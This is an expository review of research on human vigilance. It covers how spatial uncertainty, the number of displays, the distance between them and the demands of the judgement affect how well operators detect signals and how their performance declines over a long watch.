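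The effect occurs in visual field tests at eye clinics, where patients report faint lights at unpredictable places. *The Effect of Attentional Cueing and Spatial Uncertainty in Visual Field Testing* reports that telling people where the lights would appear improved their contrast sensitivity for the smallest lights but not for the largest. The benefit shrank as the number of named places increased. A patient's score for small lights therefore depends partly on uncertainty about where they will appear.

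On the present evidence, uncertainty reduction is the safer explanation when a signal stays visible long enough to inspect, and attention probably also improves perception when something else quickly replaces the signal. If the problem is mostly one of decision, a display could mark the place of each new event as it appears, as the markers did for the striped patches, and remove much of the effect of not knowing the place in advance. If the next image will quickly replace the event, the operator needs to know the place beforehand.

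### Spatial uncertainty over a long watch

Cueing experiments use short trials with frequent targets, so they provide little evidence about what happens after half an hour. Bahri therefore tested cues in a 30-minute vigil. In the first experiment, with 40 people, events came 15 or 30 times a minute. A cue appeared 350 milliseconds before an event and pointed to either the correct side or the opposite one. Correct cues raised d' only at the slower rate, possibly because people didn't have time to use them at the faster rate.

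Bahri's results for the decline are hard to interpret. At the slower rate, d' stayed steady after correct cues and rose during the watch after wrong ones. A second experiment, with 45 people, used only the slower rate and varied the delay between cue and event. At 350 milliseconds, d' fell more after correct cues, but at 550 milliseconds it fell more after wrong ones. Bahri attributes the decline to an inhibition that builds up as people keep orienting to the same places. The reversal at the longer delay surprised Bahri and makes this explanation less convincing. Cues can help during a vigil, but these experiments do not establish that they slow the decline.

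Older findings were just as mixed. Milosevic lists four studies from 1958 to 1965 in which simple detection measures did not change during watches with spatial uncertainty, and three from 1964 to 1969 with some evidence of a decline. Jane Mackworth reviewed such work in 1970 and concluded that spatial uncertainty considerably affects overall detection, but that its effect on the decline was less well established than that of temporal uncertainty.

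More recent experiments have added physical measures of strain. Funke, Warm and colleagues (2017), in *The Neuroergonomics Of Vigilance*, had people control simulated drones and watch for flight paths that would end in a collision. The drones appeared either in one fixed place on the display or at random in any of five. When the place was uncertain, people detected fewer collision paths, blood flow to their brains (measured with ultrasound) fell further during the watch, and their eyes were closed for more of the time.

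Funke and colleagues had predicted both changes because people search the display more when they don't know where a signal will appear, and they conclude that this uncertainty makes monitoring more taxing. The eye measure fits that explanation well, since constant searching could tire the eyes. The fall in blood flow is harder to interpret because it might reflect either an exhausted mental resource, as resource theory proposes, or reduced effort. Drowsy eyes may be a cause of misses as well as a sign of strain, because people can't see a collision path while their eyes are closed.

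Not knowing where a danger will appear may also matter in partly automated cars, where the driver has to watch for dangers the car cannot detect. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a simulator experiment in which 60 licensed drivers watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections. Their accuracy was at best about 88% in the first ten minutes, and it fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes. The researchers varied both how often events occurred and how uncertain their location was, so the larger losses cannot be attributed to location alone.

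Listeners can hear a signal from either side without turning towards it, which makes sound useful for testing spatial uncertainty. In *Auditory vigilance task performance and cerebral hemodynamics*, Hess and Greenlee (2024) had people listen to a series of sounds and report any that were shorter than usual. The sounds alternated regularly between left and right for some listeners and came from a random side (one bit of uncertainty) for others. Detections declined during the watch in both conditions, but more steeply when the side was random. Blood flow on the right side of the brain was also lower in the random condition.

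This is hard to explain by looking in the wrong place or by the extra false alarms in the ten-location calculation, because the listeners did not have to look anywhere and, if only one sound played at a time, had only one thing to judge. They may have needed a moment to shift attention to the correct ear, which would matter when a signal differs from a neutral event by only a small part of a brief sound. Regular alternation might also have given them a rhythm that made the length of each sound easier to judge. Because the steeper decline was in correct detections, growing caution about reporting a signal could account for some of it.

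Hess and Greenlee's result is the clearest evidence here that an unpredictable location can speed the decline. Neither Milosevic nor Adams and Boulter found this effect, though both studies used more spatial uncertainty. Hess and Greenlee's signals were short sounds, whereas Adams and Boulter's numbers stayed on for five seconds and Milosevic's lights left observers about three seconds to rest between flashes. The results may differ because brief events demand constant readiness, but nobody has varied that demand directly. The effect also seems to depend on the sense involved, since Hess and Greenlee contrast their finding with recent research in which spatial uncertainty had no effect on monitoring by touch.

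## Watching several displays at once

Source complexity is the number of sources an observer must watch at the same time. For example, a nurse watching the heart traces of eight patients has eight sources. Adding sources often changes a display in other ways that also make signals harder to catch. The table compares four possible changes to a panel of four dials.

| Change to the panel | What increases |
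|---|---|
| Four more dials, any of which can give a signal | Source complexity, and usually spatial uncertainty |
| Signals come from the four dials in random order instead of a fixed one | Spatial uncertainty |
| Four more dials that the observer can ignore | Clutter |
| A smaller pointer movement now counts as a signal | Difficulty of the judgement |

Adams and Boulter raised spatial uncertainty without adding sources by randomizing the order of signals at their three boxes. Extra sources can also cause misses without spatial uncertainty. If two dials that are far apart give a brief signal at the same moment, an observer who knows where both signals will appear still cannot read both.

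Researchers often express the number of displays in bits. Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, describe one, two, four and eight displays as 0, 1, 2 and 3 bits of uncertainty. Each doubling adds one bit, but going from one display to two gives the observer one more place to look, while going from four to eight adds four.

### Checking the sources in turn

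Suppose an observer checks N sources in a fixed order, spends s seconds on each and then starts again. Each source gets one look every N × s seconds. If the observer notices any signal that is present when a look begins, the chance of catching a signal that lasts T seconds is

min(1, T / (N × s))

The next look comes an average of N × s / 2 seconds after a persistent signal begins, and at most N × s seconds after. The table gives the results for half-second looks and two-second signals.

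| Sources | Time between looks at the same source | Two-second signals caught | Average wait of a persistent signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 100% | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 2 s | 100% | 1 s |
| 8 | 4 s | 50% | 2 s |
| 16 | 8 s | 25% | 4 s |

Extra sources cause no misses until a full round takes longer than a signal lasts. After that, doubling the number of sources halves the detections. A designer who tested this observer with two sources and then with four would find perfect detection both times and might conclude that the observer could also handle eight. Response times would reveal the problem earlier, because the average wait doubles each time the number of sources doubles.

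Unlike this observer, real observers miss some signals that they look straight at. If they notice only 80% of those, the 50% in the table becomes 40%. They may also check sources in no particular order. An observer who picks one of the eight sources at random for each look catches 41% of the two-second signals and takes nearly four seconds, on average, to find a persistent one. But people can notice some signals in peripheral vision, which the formula ignores.

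### Why people look where they do

An observing response is the act of turning the eyes, head or attention to a source. Researchers can film the eyes and head, but they usually cannot see a shift of attention between two sounds. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) remark in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* that people would visibly sample sounds too if their ears were as mobile as a donkey's.

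Some misses in ordinary vigils probably happen because people stop making observing responses. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1968 study by Hatfield and Loeb in which people monitored a visual display as well as sounds when the display was arranged so that they couldn't look away. With several sources to watch, even a fully attentive person has to look away from most of them most of the time, so it matters how people divide their looks.

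In an early study, Fitts and colleagues recorded where 40 pilots looked while landing, and argued that the number of looks at an instrument measured its importance. According to *Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018), Moray later suggested that the pilots may instead have looked most at the instruments with the fastest needles. Fitts and colleagues had not recorded how the needles moved, so their data could not show which explanation was right.

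Moray's suggestion came from the work of John Senders, who thought that people look at a source in proportion to how fast it changes. Senders started from the sampling theorem from communication theory. If the highest frequency in a pointer's movement (its bandwidth) is W cycles per second, an observer who looks at the dial at least 2W times a second can reconstruct the whole movement. The observer therefore has to look once a second at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz, and once every ten seconds at one with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz.

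Looks also take time, and more precise readings take longer. Senders and colleagues give the length of a look as

D = K × log₂(A / E) + C

A is the typical size of the pointer's movement and E is the error the observer can accept, so log₂(A / E) is the information in one reading, in bits. K is the time the observer needs to take in one bit, and C is the time for the eye movement and the shortest possible look. The dial takes up a fraction 2W × D of the observer's time. If the fractions for all the dials add up to more than 1, the observer can't keep up.

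Problems start before that point, because two dials may need a look at the same moment. Senders and colleagues assumed that an observer attends to one source at a time, so one dial has to wait, and the observer may miss what it shows in the meantime. Waits become more common when any source needs more frequent or longer looks.

### Senders's dials

In Senders's first experiment, as Eisma and colleagues describe it, five students watched four dials for an hour a day on 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The dials' bandwidths ranged from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. The number of looks per second rose with bandwidth in an almost perfectly straight line, by 2.44 for each extra hertz, which is fairly close to the 2 that the theorem requires.

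Later experiments with six dials, from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, also gave a straight line, but its slope was only 0.61. The slope fell short partly because looks were counted from film of the eyes, which shows two looks in a row at the same dial as one long look. In one of these experiments, Senders and colleagues corrected for such repeats and obtained a slope of 1.34, still well below 2.

The observers looked too often at the slow dials and too seldom at the fast ones. In theory they needed to look at the slowest dial about every 17 seconds, but they looked roughly every five. They needed to look at the fastest dial 0.96 times a second but looked 0.82 times, even after the correction. Forgetting may explain the extra looks. An observer who last read a dial ten seconds ago is unsure what it shows now, partly because the pointer has moved and partly because the memory has faded. The six dials together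 required 2.4 looks a second, close to the 2.5 that Senders and colleagues took as the limit, so extra looks at slow dials left fewer for fast ones.

The sampling theorem doesn't strictly apply to this task, as Senders and colleagues acknowledged, because someone watching for a pointer to cross a limit doesn't need to reconstruct its whole movement. They argue that the frequency of looks should be proportional to bandwidth only if all the pointers swing equally widely and have equally distant limits, as their dials were meant to. On a real control panel, a fast pointer that never comes near its limit may need fewer looks than a slow one that hovers just below its limit.

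An equipment failure during the six-dial work showed that an observer may gradually stop looking at a source that no longer changes. The fastest dial went dead while the researchers were filming one observer. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and 9 in the third, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She divided the freed looks fairly evenly among the other five dials. Senders and colleagues describe the decline as the extinction of an observing response.

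One observer is very little evidence, and a motionless pointer is a stronger sign that nothing will happen than one that still moves but rarely crosses its limit. But if people gradually stop looking at any source that never gives a signal, they will be most likely to miss a brief signal where signals are rarest.

### Tracking the eyes

Senders could not record eye movements and pointer positions at the same time, so could not tell whether observers followed a learned schedule or reacted to what the dials showed. Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and an eye tracker. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of dials with the original bandwidths and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its threshold.

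The number of looks again rose linearly with bandwidth, with slopes between 0.61 and 0.68 in successive videos. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, a review by Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, lists this linear relation among Senders's key findings. The relation has now been found in far more than five observers.

But the students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also tended to look at pointers that were moving fast, so they were not following a fixed schedule. The slope also depended on how the dials were arranged. It was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle and 0.44 when they were in opposite corners, the arrangement that required the longest eye movements.

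These results fit a broader model by Wickens and colleagues, in which four things determine where people look: how much a source stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often they expect something to happen there, and how much it matters. Of these, Senders's bandwidth covers only how often people expect something to happen.

Students in the 2018 experiment caught only about half of the threshold crossings. They caught 31% on the slowest dial and at least 47% on each of the others. These percentages are rough because a press counted as a hit if it came within half a second of a crossing on any dial, and crossings came about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could easily count for another. The slowest dial also had the fewest crossings to average over.

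Fast pointers could attract looks because people have learned to expect more crossings there, or because they notice the movement from the corner of the eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, separated these explanations by blocking peripheral vision. Their 33 students saw the same dials either in full or through a round window that followed their gaze and was just large enough to show one dial. With the window, the slope fell from 0.47 to 0.095. The students also looked at each dial for longer, and their hit rate fell from 47% to 31%.

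Some of the drop in hits reflects greater reluctance to press, since false presses also fell by half. That reluctance is less able to explain the change in where the students looked. Without peripheral vision, they divided their looks almost evenly, much like the observer who checks every source in turn.

Expectations still matter. The videos lasted a minute, and each had a different arrangement of dials, so the students had little time to learn which ones were fast. Even so, they gave the fast dials a larger share of their time at the end of a video than at the start, with or without the window. Senders's observers, by contrast, practised for at least ten hours before filming. An operator who has used the same panel for years may rely much more on expectation, which helps when signals come from the usual places but hurts otherwise.

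### One to eight displays of numbers

In most monitoring tasks, observers have to pick out rare signals from separate neutral events rather than watch pointers that move continuously. Szalma and Teo tested 318 students on such a task. The screen showed two square grids side by side, each with four cells in which two-digit numbers appeared. A number was a signal if its digits were the same or differed by one, as in 99 or 54. The students had to press the space bar for signals and do nothing for other numbers.

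Each student watched one, two, four and eight cells in separate 12-minute runs, in an order that varied between students. Red outlines marked the cells before each run and disappeared when it began. The numbers stayed on for 2.5 seconds, the shortest time in which people in a pilot study could scan all eight cells. Depending on their group, students saw 8, 12, 16 or 20 events a minute. The first three minutes of each run were practice, so the results are averages over the remaining nine.

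The table shows the results for the slowest and fastest groups. The values of d' come from a rough calculation that Szalma and Teo did not make, based on the group averages.

| Displays | Hits, 8 events a minute | False alarms | d' | Hits, 20 events a minute | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | 4.0 | 88% | 1% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 89% | 3% | 3.1 | 76% | 2% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 87% | 2% | 3.2 | 63% | 3% | 2.2 |
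| 8 | 55% | 10% | 1.4 | 28% | 6% | 1.0 |

With eight displays, students missed nearly half of the signals at the slow rate and nearly three-quarters at the fast one. They also raised more false alarms than with one display, so greater caution cannot explain the misses. The typical time for a correct response rose from 1.1 seconds with one display to 2.1 with eight at the slow rate, and from 1.0 to 1.6 at the fast rate.

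### How much of the loss is decision noise

Some loss is unavoidable because extra displays create more chances for false alarms, and the formulas from the ten-location calculation give its expected size. Suppose a student has the same d' for each of eight displays as for a single one, takes in all eight fully, and sets the cut-off to produce the false-alarm rate that Szalma and Teo observed. The next table compares this student's predicted hit rates with the actual ones.

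| Displays | Predicted, 8 events a minute | Observed | Predicted, 20 events a minute | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 92% | 87% | 86% | 63% |
| 8 | 96% | 55% | 87% | 28% |

(The prediction for eight displays is slightly higher than for four because students raised more false alarms with eight, which implies a lower cut-off.)

At the slow rate, students caught 8 percentage points fewer signals with four displays than with one, and decision noise alone accounts for 3 of those points. With eight displays, it leaves 41 points of the drop unexplained at the slow rate and 59 at the fast rate. The calculation is crude because it treats each group as one average person, assumes that no event contained two signals, and uses false-alarm rates rounded to the nearest percent. Rounding could change the predictions by a few points, which is too little to explain the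 drops with eight displays.

Scanning time could account for the gap at the slow rate. If students looked at each number for about 0.55 seconds, they would reach 57% of the signals on eight displays before the numbers disappeared. Together with decision noise, that gives the observed 55%. Scanning four displays would take 2.2 of the 2.5 seconds available, which fits the small loss with four displays. But the 0.55 seconds was chosen to fit the result, and it is longer than the pilot study implied, since people who could scan eight numbers in 2.5 seconds were spending about 0.3 seconds on each. Some students may instead have scanned quickly and misjudged what they saw.

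Neither explanation accounts for the effect of event rate. The numbers stayed on for 2.5 seconds in every group, so students should have looked at the same share of them in time whether events came 8 or 20 times a minute. If each look took 0.55 seconds, the hit rate at 20 events a minute should have been about 86% with four displays and about 50% with eight, but it was 63% and 28%.

The empty time between events might explain part of this. At 8 events a minute, no new numbers appeared for five seconds after each set disappeared, so students could finish a judgement from memory. At 20 a minute, the next set appeared after half a second. Szalma and Teo also kept the number of signals at ten in every three minutes, so the share of events that were signals works out to about 42% at the slow rate and 17% at the fast rate. They acknowledge that this mixes the effect of event rate with that of signal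 probability, although event rate also has an effect of its own.

Correct responses came sooner when events were more frequent, so Szalma and Teo suggest that students dealt with the fast rate by favouring speed over accuracy. This is plausible, but the response times include only signals that students detected. If students at the fast rate missed most of the signals they would have reached late, the remaining responses would look quicker even if nobody had decided to hurry.

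### Workload

After each run, students rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index. The ratings about doubled between one display and eight:

| Displays | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 events a minute | 23 | 30 | 34 | 53 |
| 20 events a minute | 30 | 37 | 44 | 56 |

Students felt the shortage of time most. At the slow rate, ratings rose from 24 to 71 for time pressure and from 33 to 67 for effort. Students also reported more distress after watching more displays, but they worried slightly less, perhaps because a busy task leaves less room for other thoughts.

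Extra effort did not prevent the misses. Szalma and Teo take this to mean that performance depended on the time needed to scan the screen, which trying harder could not shorten. Going from one display to eight raised workload by a similar amount at all four event rates, but it reduced hits most at the fastest rate. Students who watched eight displays rated their workload nearly the same at 8 events a minute as at 20 (53 and 56), although those at the faster rate caught only half as many signals. A manager who used workload ratings to decide how many displays an operator can handle would therefore see little sign of the extra misses.

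Szalma and Teo tested Hancock and Warm's theory that people meet rising demands with extra effort and begin to feel the strain before their performance suffers. They had hoped to find this order, but the results did not show it. Hits declined steeply once students had to watch eight displays, as the theory allows, but workload rose gradually, with no separate early warning of the decline.

Each run was short, and the students were beginners with three minutes of practice per run. People who knew the task well might recognise a signal at a glance and so run out of time later. With eight displays, unlike with four, students also had to watch both grids and cross the space between them, so distance as well as number may have contributed to the large loss between four and eight displays.

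### Displays and the difficulty of the judgement

Extra displays impair some kinds of judgement more than others. In *Effects of Multiple-Signal Discrimination on Vigilance Performance and Perceived Workload*, Grubb, Warm and colleagues (1995) had people watch one, two or four indicators on a simulated aircraft display. As in Scerbo and colleagues' experiment with pairs of lines, some judgements required only what was on the screen (a simultaneous task), while others required comparing it with a remembered standard (a successive task).

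As the number of indicators rose, people detected fewer signals and rated the workload higher. Both effects were stronger in the simultaneous task. This was unexpected, because earlier studies with a single display had found successive tasks more demanding. Grubb and colleagues suggest that successive tasks may have an advantage when people have to scan.

They do not establish why. An observer who compares two parts of an indicator may have to look at both, which makes each check take longer, whereas an observer who knows the standard well might need only one look. In the scanning formula, the simultaneous task would then have a larger s, and each added indicator would take more time. The successive task may also have been hard enough with one indicator that performance had less room to fall. A designer cannot assume that the judgement that is easier with one display will still be easier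 with four.

Teo and Szalma (2011), in *The Effects Of Task Type And Source Complexity On Vigilance Performance*, varied both the number of displays and the type of judgement people had to make. Sensory judgements required detecting a physical difference, while cognitive judgements involved symbols such as numbers. People performed worse on the cognitive task and found it more demanding and stressful, the reverse of earlier findings. With more displays, performance was also lower and workload higher. The two kinds of task probably differed in difficulty as well as in kind, so the result is better evidence that the type of judgement matters than that cognitive monitoring is harder in general.

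Both experiments show why the number of displays is a poor measure of demand by itself. An operator who needs a quarter of a second to read a gauge can check four gauges in one second, but would need twenty seconds to read two pages of text that take ten seconds each.

### The distance between displays

Adding displays usually spreads them over a wider area, so it is hard to tell whether people do worse because of the number of displays or the distance between them. Adams and Boulter (1962) varied only the distance, in an experiment Adams describes in his report. Thirty people each watched four small boxes on a curved track for two and a half hours at a time and pressed a button when a number appeared in any of them. The outermost boxes were 18, 36, 72 or 144 degrees apart, and everyone watched all four arrangements on different days.

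At 18 and 36 degrees, people could scan the boxes with eye movements alone. At 72 degrees they needed some head movement to scan comfortably, and at 144 degrees they could not scan the boxes without it. Half the people only had to press the button. The others also had to remember the last number at each box and report it when the next one appeared there.

The numbers stayed on for five seconds, and people detected 98% of them. The scanning formula would predict almost no misses if checking each box took no more than 1.25 seconds, because people could then check all four within five seconds. The separation of the boxes reliably affected response time. Adams and Boulter had also expected wide separations to keep people alert, because turning the head is stimulating, but the effect of separation did not change over the watch.

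Adams concluded that designers can improve monitoring by reducing the need for observing responses. Eisma and colleagues' results with dials on a single screen support this, though the benefit was small. Students caught 53% of threshold crossings in the arrangement that required the least eye movement and 48% in the one that required the most. The arrangements also differed in which dial sat where, and the percentage caught did not fall steadily as the required eye movement increased.

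Moving displays closer together shortens only the time people spend moving their eyes between them. Suppose each look takes half a second, and a fifth of that goes on moving the eyes. Even removing all of that time would only cut a round of eight sources from 4 seconds to 3.2, and raise the share of two-second signals caught from 50% to about 63%. Without even shorter looks, the observer would catch every signal only if there were no more than five sources or the signals lasted at least 3.2 seconds.

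## Whether more displays speed the decline

Extra displays lower detection from the first minute of a watch. Researchers have disagreed since the late 1950s about whether extra displays also make performance decline faster. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the problem perplexing, because experimenters have both amplified and eliminated the decline by making tasks more complex.

### Jerison's three clocks

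Both sides cite Harry Jerison, who in the 1950s had people watch three clocks at once, each modelled on Mackworth's. Adams lists two of Jerison's 1957 reports among six studies of complex displays that found no decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1963 publication by Jerison for the opposite result, that performance with three displays declined from the first signal instead of after the usual five or ten minutes.

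Jerison (1959) took the first view. Nine people watched the clocks in two-hour sessions, and their performance in quiet conditions did not decline, contrary to Mackworth's result.

The two readings probably rest on the same data. Jerison had compared one clock with three by 1957. He soon returned to the shape of the curve, since The Online Books Page's *More about Harry J. Jerison* lists a 1958 report on the length of the vigil and the "decrement function". He may have tested more people before 1963, but he did not need new data to reach a different reading. Half-hour averages, which Teichner criticized, can hide a decline that is obvious when the results are examined signal by signal. The table shows two invented watches with 12 signals in each half-hour.

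| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Signal 4 onwards | First half-hour | Later half-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid early decline | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 46% | 40% |
| No decline | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the first watch, detection halves by the fourth signal, but the half-hour averages fall by only 6 points. Each average is based on 108 signals across nine observers, and chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such averages by about 7 points.

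Low scores on the first few signals may also have nothing to do with decline. If an observer can look at only one of the three clocks at each step, and the jumps are too brief to catch afterwards, the observer will detect about a third of them from the start of the task to the end. The same observer would do much better with one clock, so comparing scores on one clock and three cannot show that detection has declined.

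Detection might also have started too low for lapses to reduce it much, which would hide them. But Jerison's observers seem to have had room to get worse. By the last half-hour, their results in noise differed from those in quiet, and his remark that vigilance did not suffer "as a result of fatigue alone" suggests that it did suffer when noise was added.

### Six aircraft or thirty-six

Adams thought that more displays might even reduce the decline. According to the arousal hypothesis, people stay alert when enough stimulation reaches the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem that activates the rest of the brain. A crowded screen supplies more stimulation.

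Sixty people watched the air-defence display for three hours. It showed either 6 or 36 aircraft symbols, and a letter changed about once every five minutes. Half the observers in each group only had to report the change and key in the aircraft's number. The others also had to decide whether the aircraft was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even.

People responded more slowly with 36 symbols, but they did not slow down more during the watch. In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) found that response times rose by about one second over the three hours at both loads. In separate tests for each group, Adams found reliable slowing only among people who did not have to make a decision.

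The extra symbols therefore neither prevented the decline nor made it worse. Adams suggested that six symbols might already be stimulating enough, or that people need variety and 36 similar symbols provide little. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the number of symbols.

Practice did not remove the decline either. Twelve people watched the crowded display for three hours a day on nine consecutive days, and again after a week's rest. They took roughly three times as long to notice signals as people in a matching experiment with six symbols. They got faster until about the seventh day but still slowed down within most sessions.

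Across nine experiments, Adams never found an average increase of more than two seconds. He concluded that the decline hardly matters for most systems that display letters or numbers and have signals lasting several seconds. He added that real operators' performance is unlikely to decline at all, because they often have to make decisions about what they see. Thackray and colleagues cite Elliott, who noted in 1960 that the usual form of the classic decline had never appeared in close simulations of radar or sonar search.

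*Vigilance and Target Detection* says that observers in this line of research missed a fair number of signals, although their performance declined little. But in Adams's own report, observers detected nearly all the signals. The description may come from a later experiment in the series, published in 1965.

### Larger declines with 16 and 32 symbols

Howell, Johnston and Goldstein (1966) found a far larger decline, according to Thackray and colleagues. Their observers watched a grid with 64 positions for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or disappeared. The grid held about 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols, and changes came 36 or 90 times an hour. Responses slowed in every condition, but most with 32 symbols and 36 changes an hour, where the average delay rose from 8 to 22 seconds. The longest delays rose from 24 to 46 seconds, while the shortest did not change.

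Thackray and colleagues wanted to know which result would hold for automated air traffic control. They had 48 male students watch for two hours a simulated radar screen showing 4, 8 or 16 aircraft. A block of letters and numbers beside each aircraft gave its identity, altitude and speed. Ten times every half-hour, one altitude changed to 999, well outside the normal range, and stayed that way until the student reported it or a minute passed. The students missed one signal out of 1,920.

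Response times averaged 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 with 8 and 7.6 with 16. Only the group with 16 became reliably slower during the watch. In that group, each person's longest delay in a half-hour rose from an average of 17 seconds at the start to 23 at the end. The shortest delays did not change reliably, and Thackray and colleagues inferred that these students were lapsing more often.

Results are largely consistent for light loads. With four to eight symbols, people in four experiments took an average of 3.4 seconds to notice a simple change, and Thackray and colleagues judged the decline small or absent. Results for heavier loads conflict. Adams's observers watched more symbols than anyone else's but slowed by only a second.

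### Seconds, percentages and missed signals

Part of the conflict comes from measuring the decline in seconds. Suppose an observer's chance of noticing a signal is the same in every second it is present, and tiredness lengthens the average delay by a third, however many aircraft there are. The table starts from the averages Thackray and colleagues found and also shows what would happen if reports after five seconds counted as misses.

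| | Average delay, early | Average delay, later | Reported within 5 s, early | Reported within 5 s, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aircraft | 2.5 s | 3.3 s | 86% | 78% |
| 16 aircraft | 7.6 s | 10.1 s | 48% | 39% |

Over the watch, detection time rises by 0.8 seconds with four aircraft and by 2.5 seconds, about three times as much, with 16. The proportional increase is the same, and with a five-second deadline the detection rate falls by nearly the same number of percentage points at both loads. An experimenter could also overlook an increase of 0.8 seconds but would notice one of 2.5. The radar experiment therefore shows that detection time can rise by more seconds under a heavy load, but it does not show that people tire faster.

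The same reasoning applies to Adams's result. Thackray and colleagues estimated that observers with six symbols took about 2.4 seconds, so one extra second was an increase of about 40%. If observers with 36 symbols took three times as long, as in the repeated sessions, the extra second was an increase of only about 14%. In proportion, people who watched more symbols declined less. Only Howell and colleagues' result is hard to explain away this way, because the average delay in their study nearly tripled.

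Klein and Feltmate cite Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detections do not fall during a watch when signals stay on the screen. Any decline with such signals shows up as delay, as it did in all three experiments with many symbols. The duration of the signals would help to explain why Jerison's clocks, with their brief jumps, could give a different result from Adams's letters, but not why those three experiments disagree with each other.

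### The longest delays

Adams reported average delays, which can hide a few serious ones. If one signal in ten takes ten seconds longer than before and the rest take no longer, the average rises by only one second. A ten-second delay may be harmless in an office but not in air defence, so his average increase is weak evidence that the decline is unimportant.

Adams's signals also disappeared after 20 seconds, so he could not have recorded delays like the 46 seconds that Howell and colleagues found. However, this cut-off probably lowered his average delays only slightly, because detection never fell below 96% in the first air-defence experiment and observers found virtually all signals in the later ones. Even if 4% of signals would have taken 46 seconds to find, including them would have raised an average of 7 seconds by only about 1.6 seconds.

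The long delays on the radar screen are not clear evidence of lapses either. If people have the same chance of noticing a signal in every second, and take 7.6 seconds on average, the slowest of ten responses will take about 22 seconds and the fastest less than one. Delays close to the longest that Thackray and colleagues recorded (17 to 23 seconds) could therefore occur without any lapses. If every delay grew by a third, the slowest response would take about 7 seconds longer and the fastest only a quarter of a second longer, so a general slowing would look much like a change in the longest delays alone.

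The trend in the longest delays was just large enough to be statistically significant, and the trend in the shortest was just too small (test statistics of 4.64 and 3.73, with a threshold of about 4.1), so the statistics do not separate the two well. The students did not check the aircraft in strict rotation. An observer who did, who never missed a signal when looking at it, and who waited 7.6 seconds on average would find every signal within about 15 seconds.

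Electrodes near the eyes gave more direct but ambiguous evidence of drowsiness. Six of the students watching 16 aircraft closed their eyes for at least a second while a signal was unanswered, as did four of those watching 8 and two of those watching 4. But signals went unanswered three times as long with 16 aircraft as with 4, so students watching 16 had more time to close their eyes even if they were no sleepier. The closures lasted 2.4 seconds on average, too short to account for a 20-second delay. Heart rate, body movement and students' own ratings of boredom and fatigue changed in much the same way in all three groups.

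Occasional lapses cannot explain most of the slowing in Howell and colleagues' experiment. Signals came 36 times an hour, so even a ten-minute average would include six. Adding 22 seconds to the slowest response would raise that average by less than 4 seconds, but the average rose by 14 seconds. Most responses must have become slower, unless lapses became common enough to affect most signals.

### Signals per source

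Thackray and colleagues report that roughly doubling the number of signals in that experiment removed the decline that came with many symbols. They explain this with Jerison and Pickett's theory that people keep looking at a display only as long as they find it worthwhile. With more sources and the same number of signals, a smaller share of looks finds a signal, so people would look less. Similarly, an observer of Senders's dials gradually stopped looking at one that had gone dead.

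If this explains the conflict, the decline should be greatest where each source gives a signal least often.

| Display | Sources | Signals per hour | Average time between signals at one source | Slowing during the watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar screen | 4 | 20 | 12 min | None detected |
| Symbol grid | 32 | 90 | 21 min | Little or none |
| Radar screen | 8 | 20 | 24 min | None detected |
| Air defence | 6 | 12 | 30 min | About 1 s |
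| Radar screen | 16 | 20 | 48 min | Longest delays up 6 s |
| Symbol grid | 32 | 36 | 53 min | Average delay up 14 s |
| Air defence | 36 | 12 | 3 h | About 1 s |

All but the last row fit the theory reasonably well. The theory predicts the largest decline for Adams's crowded display, which produced one of the smallest. Thackray and colleagues noticed this problem but could not readily explain it. With six symbols, Adams also found no reliable benefit from making signals five times as frequent, although the theory might predict little benefit at such a light load.

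Training may explain some of the difference. People who train with frequent signals often do better later when signals are rare. Adams's observers practised in a separate session on an earlier day, while Thackray's students practised for three minutes. Both groups had a signal every minute during practice, so they differed in how long they practised, not in how often they expected a signal. Adams's repeated sessions make this explanation less convincing, because people still slowed down within a session after days of practice.

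### Decisions and mental effort

Adams thought that making a decision about each signal kept people alert. In the first air-defence experiment, the 12 people who only reported the letter became slower, while the 12 who also had to judge the aircraft's position and number did not. The difference between the two trends was significant, which is better evidence than the separate tests of each group in the experiment with 36 symbols. Monty confirmed the effect in 1962.

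However, deciding may not have kept people more alert. Adams timed responses only up to the observer's first button press, and some people may have made the judgement before pressing. If they became quicker at deciding, this could have cancelled out a slowdown in noticing signals.

Other kinds of mental work did not reduce the slowdown. In the experiment with four display boxes, people who had to remember the last number at every box slowed down about as much as people who only pressed a button. Requiring decisions also cannot explain why the studies disagree about crowded displays, because Howell's and Thackray's observers made simple responses, and Adams's observers with 36 symbols slowed by only about a second even when they made simple responses too.

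In the 1980s researchers took up the broader idea that mentally demanding tasks reduce or prevent the decline. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites three studies from 1984 by Dember, Warm and others as confirmation. Some researchers also claimed that performance on such tasks improves during the watch. Loeb and colleagues challenged this in 1987, finding that extra demand helped only up to a rather low level, beyond which performance got worse and the decline returned.

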